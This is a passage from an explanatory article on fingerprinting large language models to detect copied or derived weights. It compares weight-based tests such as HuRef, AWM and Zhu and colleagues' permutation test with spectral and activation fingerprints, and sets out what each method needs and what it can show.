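The guarantee limits how often the test flags unrelated models, but not how often it misses copies. If someone reorders a copied model's neurons, they no longer line up with the original's, and the copy passes as unrelated. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test that uses the gated block, whose two branches must be reordered in the same way to keep the output unchanged. The test runs text through both models and pairs up their neurons twice, once by their activations in the gate branch and once by those in the linear branch. For related models the two pairings should agree, whatever order the neurons are in. Rotating the residual stream doesn't affect the test either, because activations inside the block stay the same.

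This test has no exact guarantee, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't list every transformation that might defeat it. Still, its results on the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would be, and all the related pairs scored close to zero. The researchers also trained two models from different random weights on the same data, up to 18 billion tokens, and the test did not identify them as related.

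A harder check replaced a block of neurons in Vicuna with a new one twice as wide, trained from scratch to imitate the old block. The test still detected Vicuna's connection to Llama-2 when this was done for each of the 32 layers in turn.

The same method works on parts of models, so it can trace a pruned model back to its source. Meta had said that it made the small Llama 3.2 models by pruning Llama 3.1 8B. Zhu and colleagues compared every layer of the 3-billion-weight version with every layer of the larger model and worked out which layers Meta had probably kept. They counted a match only when p was below 0.0001, so the expected number of false matches among 896 comparisons was about 0.1. They also worked out which neurons Meta had probably kept when it cut each layer from 14,336 neurons to 8,192.

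### Heavier training and larger changes

*AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the HuRef group, reports that HuRef becomes unreliable after extensive further training. Its method first uses the token embeddings to work out how someone might have reordered the residual stream's coordinates or flipped their signs. It then compares the two models' query and key weights using CKA, so rotating the query or key coordinates doesn't change the score.

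The evaluation used 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models. The related models had gone through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, pruning, up to 5.5 trillion tokens of further training, extension to images or other media, or upcycling, which reuses a model's weights to start a larger one. The table shows the AUC for telling related pairs from unrelated ones. REEF is an earlier method that applies CKA to activations.

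| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| AWM | 1.000 |
| HuRef | 0.957 |
| REEF | 0.778 |

AWM separated the two groups perfectly, and a comparison took less than 30 seconds on a gaming graphics card. Zeng and colleagues describe the risk of false accusations as near zero. However, a method that makes no mistakes on 90 unrelated pairs could still have a true error rate as high as about 3%, so the result is weaker evidence against a particular company than an exact p-value would be.

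AWM's first step also looks only for reordering and sign flips. The paper argues that normalisation rules out most other changes to the embeddings, but SliceGPT proved that once the normalisation gains are merged into the next weights, any rotation of the residual stream can leave the outputs unchanged. QuaRot rotates the models it compresses in this way, so AWM might not recognise them. The embeddings rotate too, so a tester could probably estimate the rotation from them and undo it before running AWM.

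Several other recent fingerprints rely on singular values. Rotating or permuting a matrix on either side changes its entries but not its singular values, so the models can be compared without aligning them first. *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) takes the singular values of two matrix products in each layer, which also removes the effect of rescaling. *SELF* (2025) uses singular values and eigenvalues, and could still verify a model's origin after a permutation and after linear changes to the queries and keys.

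*Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) computes its fingerprint from only the gate matrices. This seems a good choice because the gate branch can't be rescaled without changing the outputs. Once the gains are merged, the known exact transformations can therefore only rotate or reorder a gate matrix. The paper reports that the fingerprint is also stable under instruction tuning, rounding and pruning.

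Fingerprints can also come from a running model's activations. *FNF* (2026) compares patterns of activity, and recognised the common origin of Mistral-7B and Solar-10.7B, a larger model that reuses Mistral's weights. In the same tests, CKA missed this link but gave high scores to clearly unrelated models. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) follows the computation through the layers and proves that permuting the neurons, the attention coordinates or the residual stream does not change its fingerprint. Tong and colleagues, in *SeedPrints*, trace a model to the random weights it started from, and report that this works from the start of training through later adaptation.

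### What a tester needs

Most of these methods require access to the weights of both models.

| Method | What the tester needs | What a match shows |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier of Fernandez and colleagues | Leaked weights, original weights and a list of identifiers | Which recipient's copy it is |
| HuRef | Weights of both models, or the owner's published picture and proof | Same base model |
| Exact test of Zhu and colleagues | Weights of two models with the same architecture | Related starting weights, with an exact p |
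| Second test of Zhu and colleagues | Weights of both models and some text | Related parts, without an exact guarantee |
| AWM | Embeddings, query weights and key weights of both models | Same base model |
| *FNF* | Activations of both models on the same text | Common origin |
| Comparing outputs | Answers from both models | Similar behaviour |

Comparing outputs is often the only way to recognise a model behind a paid service. An exact transformation can't disguise a model from this test, but ordinary fine-tuning can. Zeng and colleagues note that even a different system prompt (the standing instructions a provider gives the model) may disguise it. The model's developer could help by publishing a fingerprint with a proof, as HuRef proposes.

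Tests based on weights have the opposite weakness. If someone trains a model from new random weights on another model's answers, Zhu and colleagues' tests count the new model as independent, although it may have learned most of what the other could do. Their tests also don't show which of two related models came first, or whether both came from a third.

A safety auditor who finds a match would still have to test how the model behaves, because a version of Llama fine-tuned to answer harmful requests would match the original just as a harmless version would.
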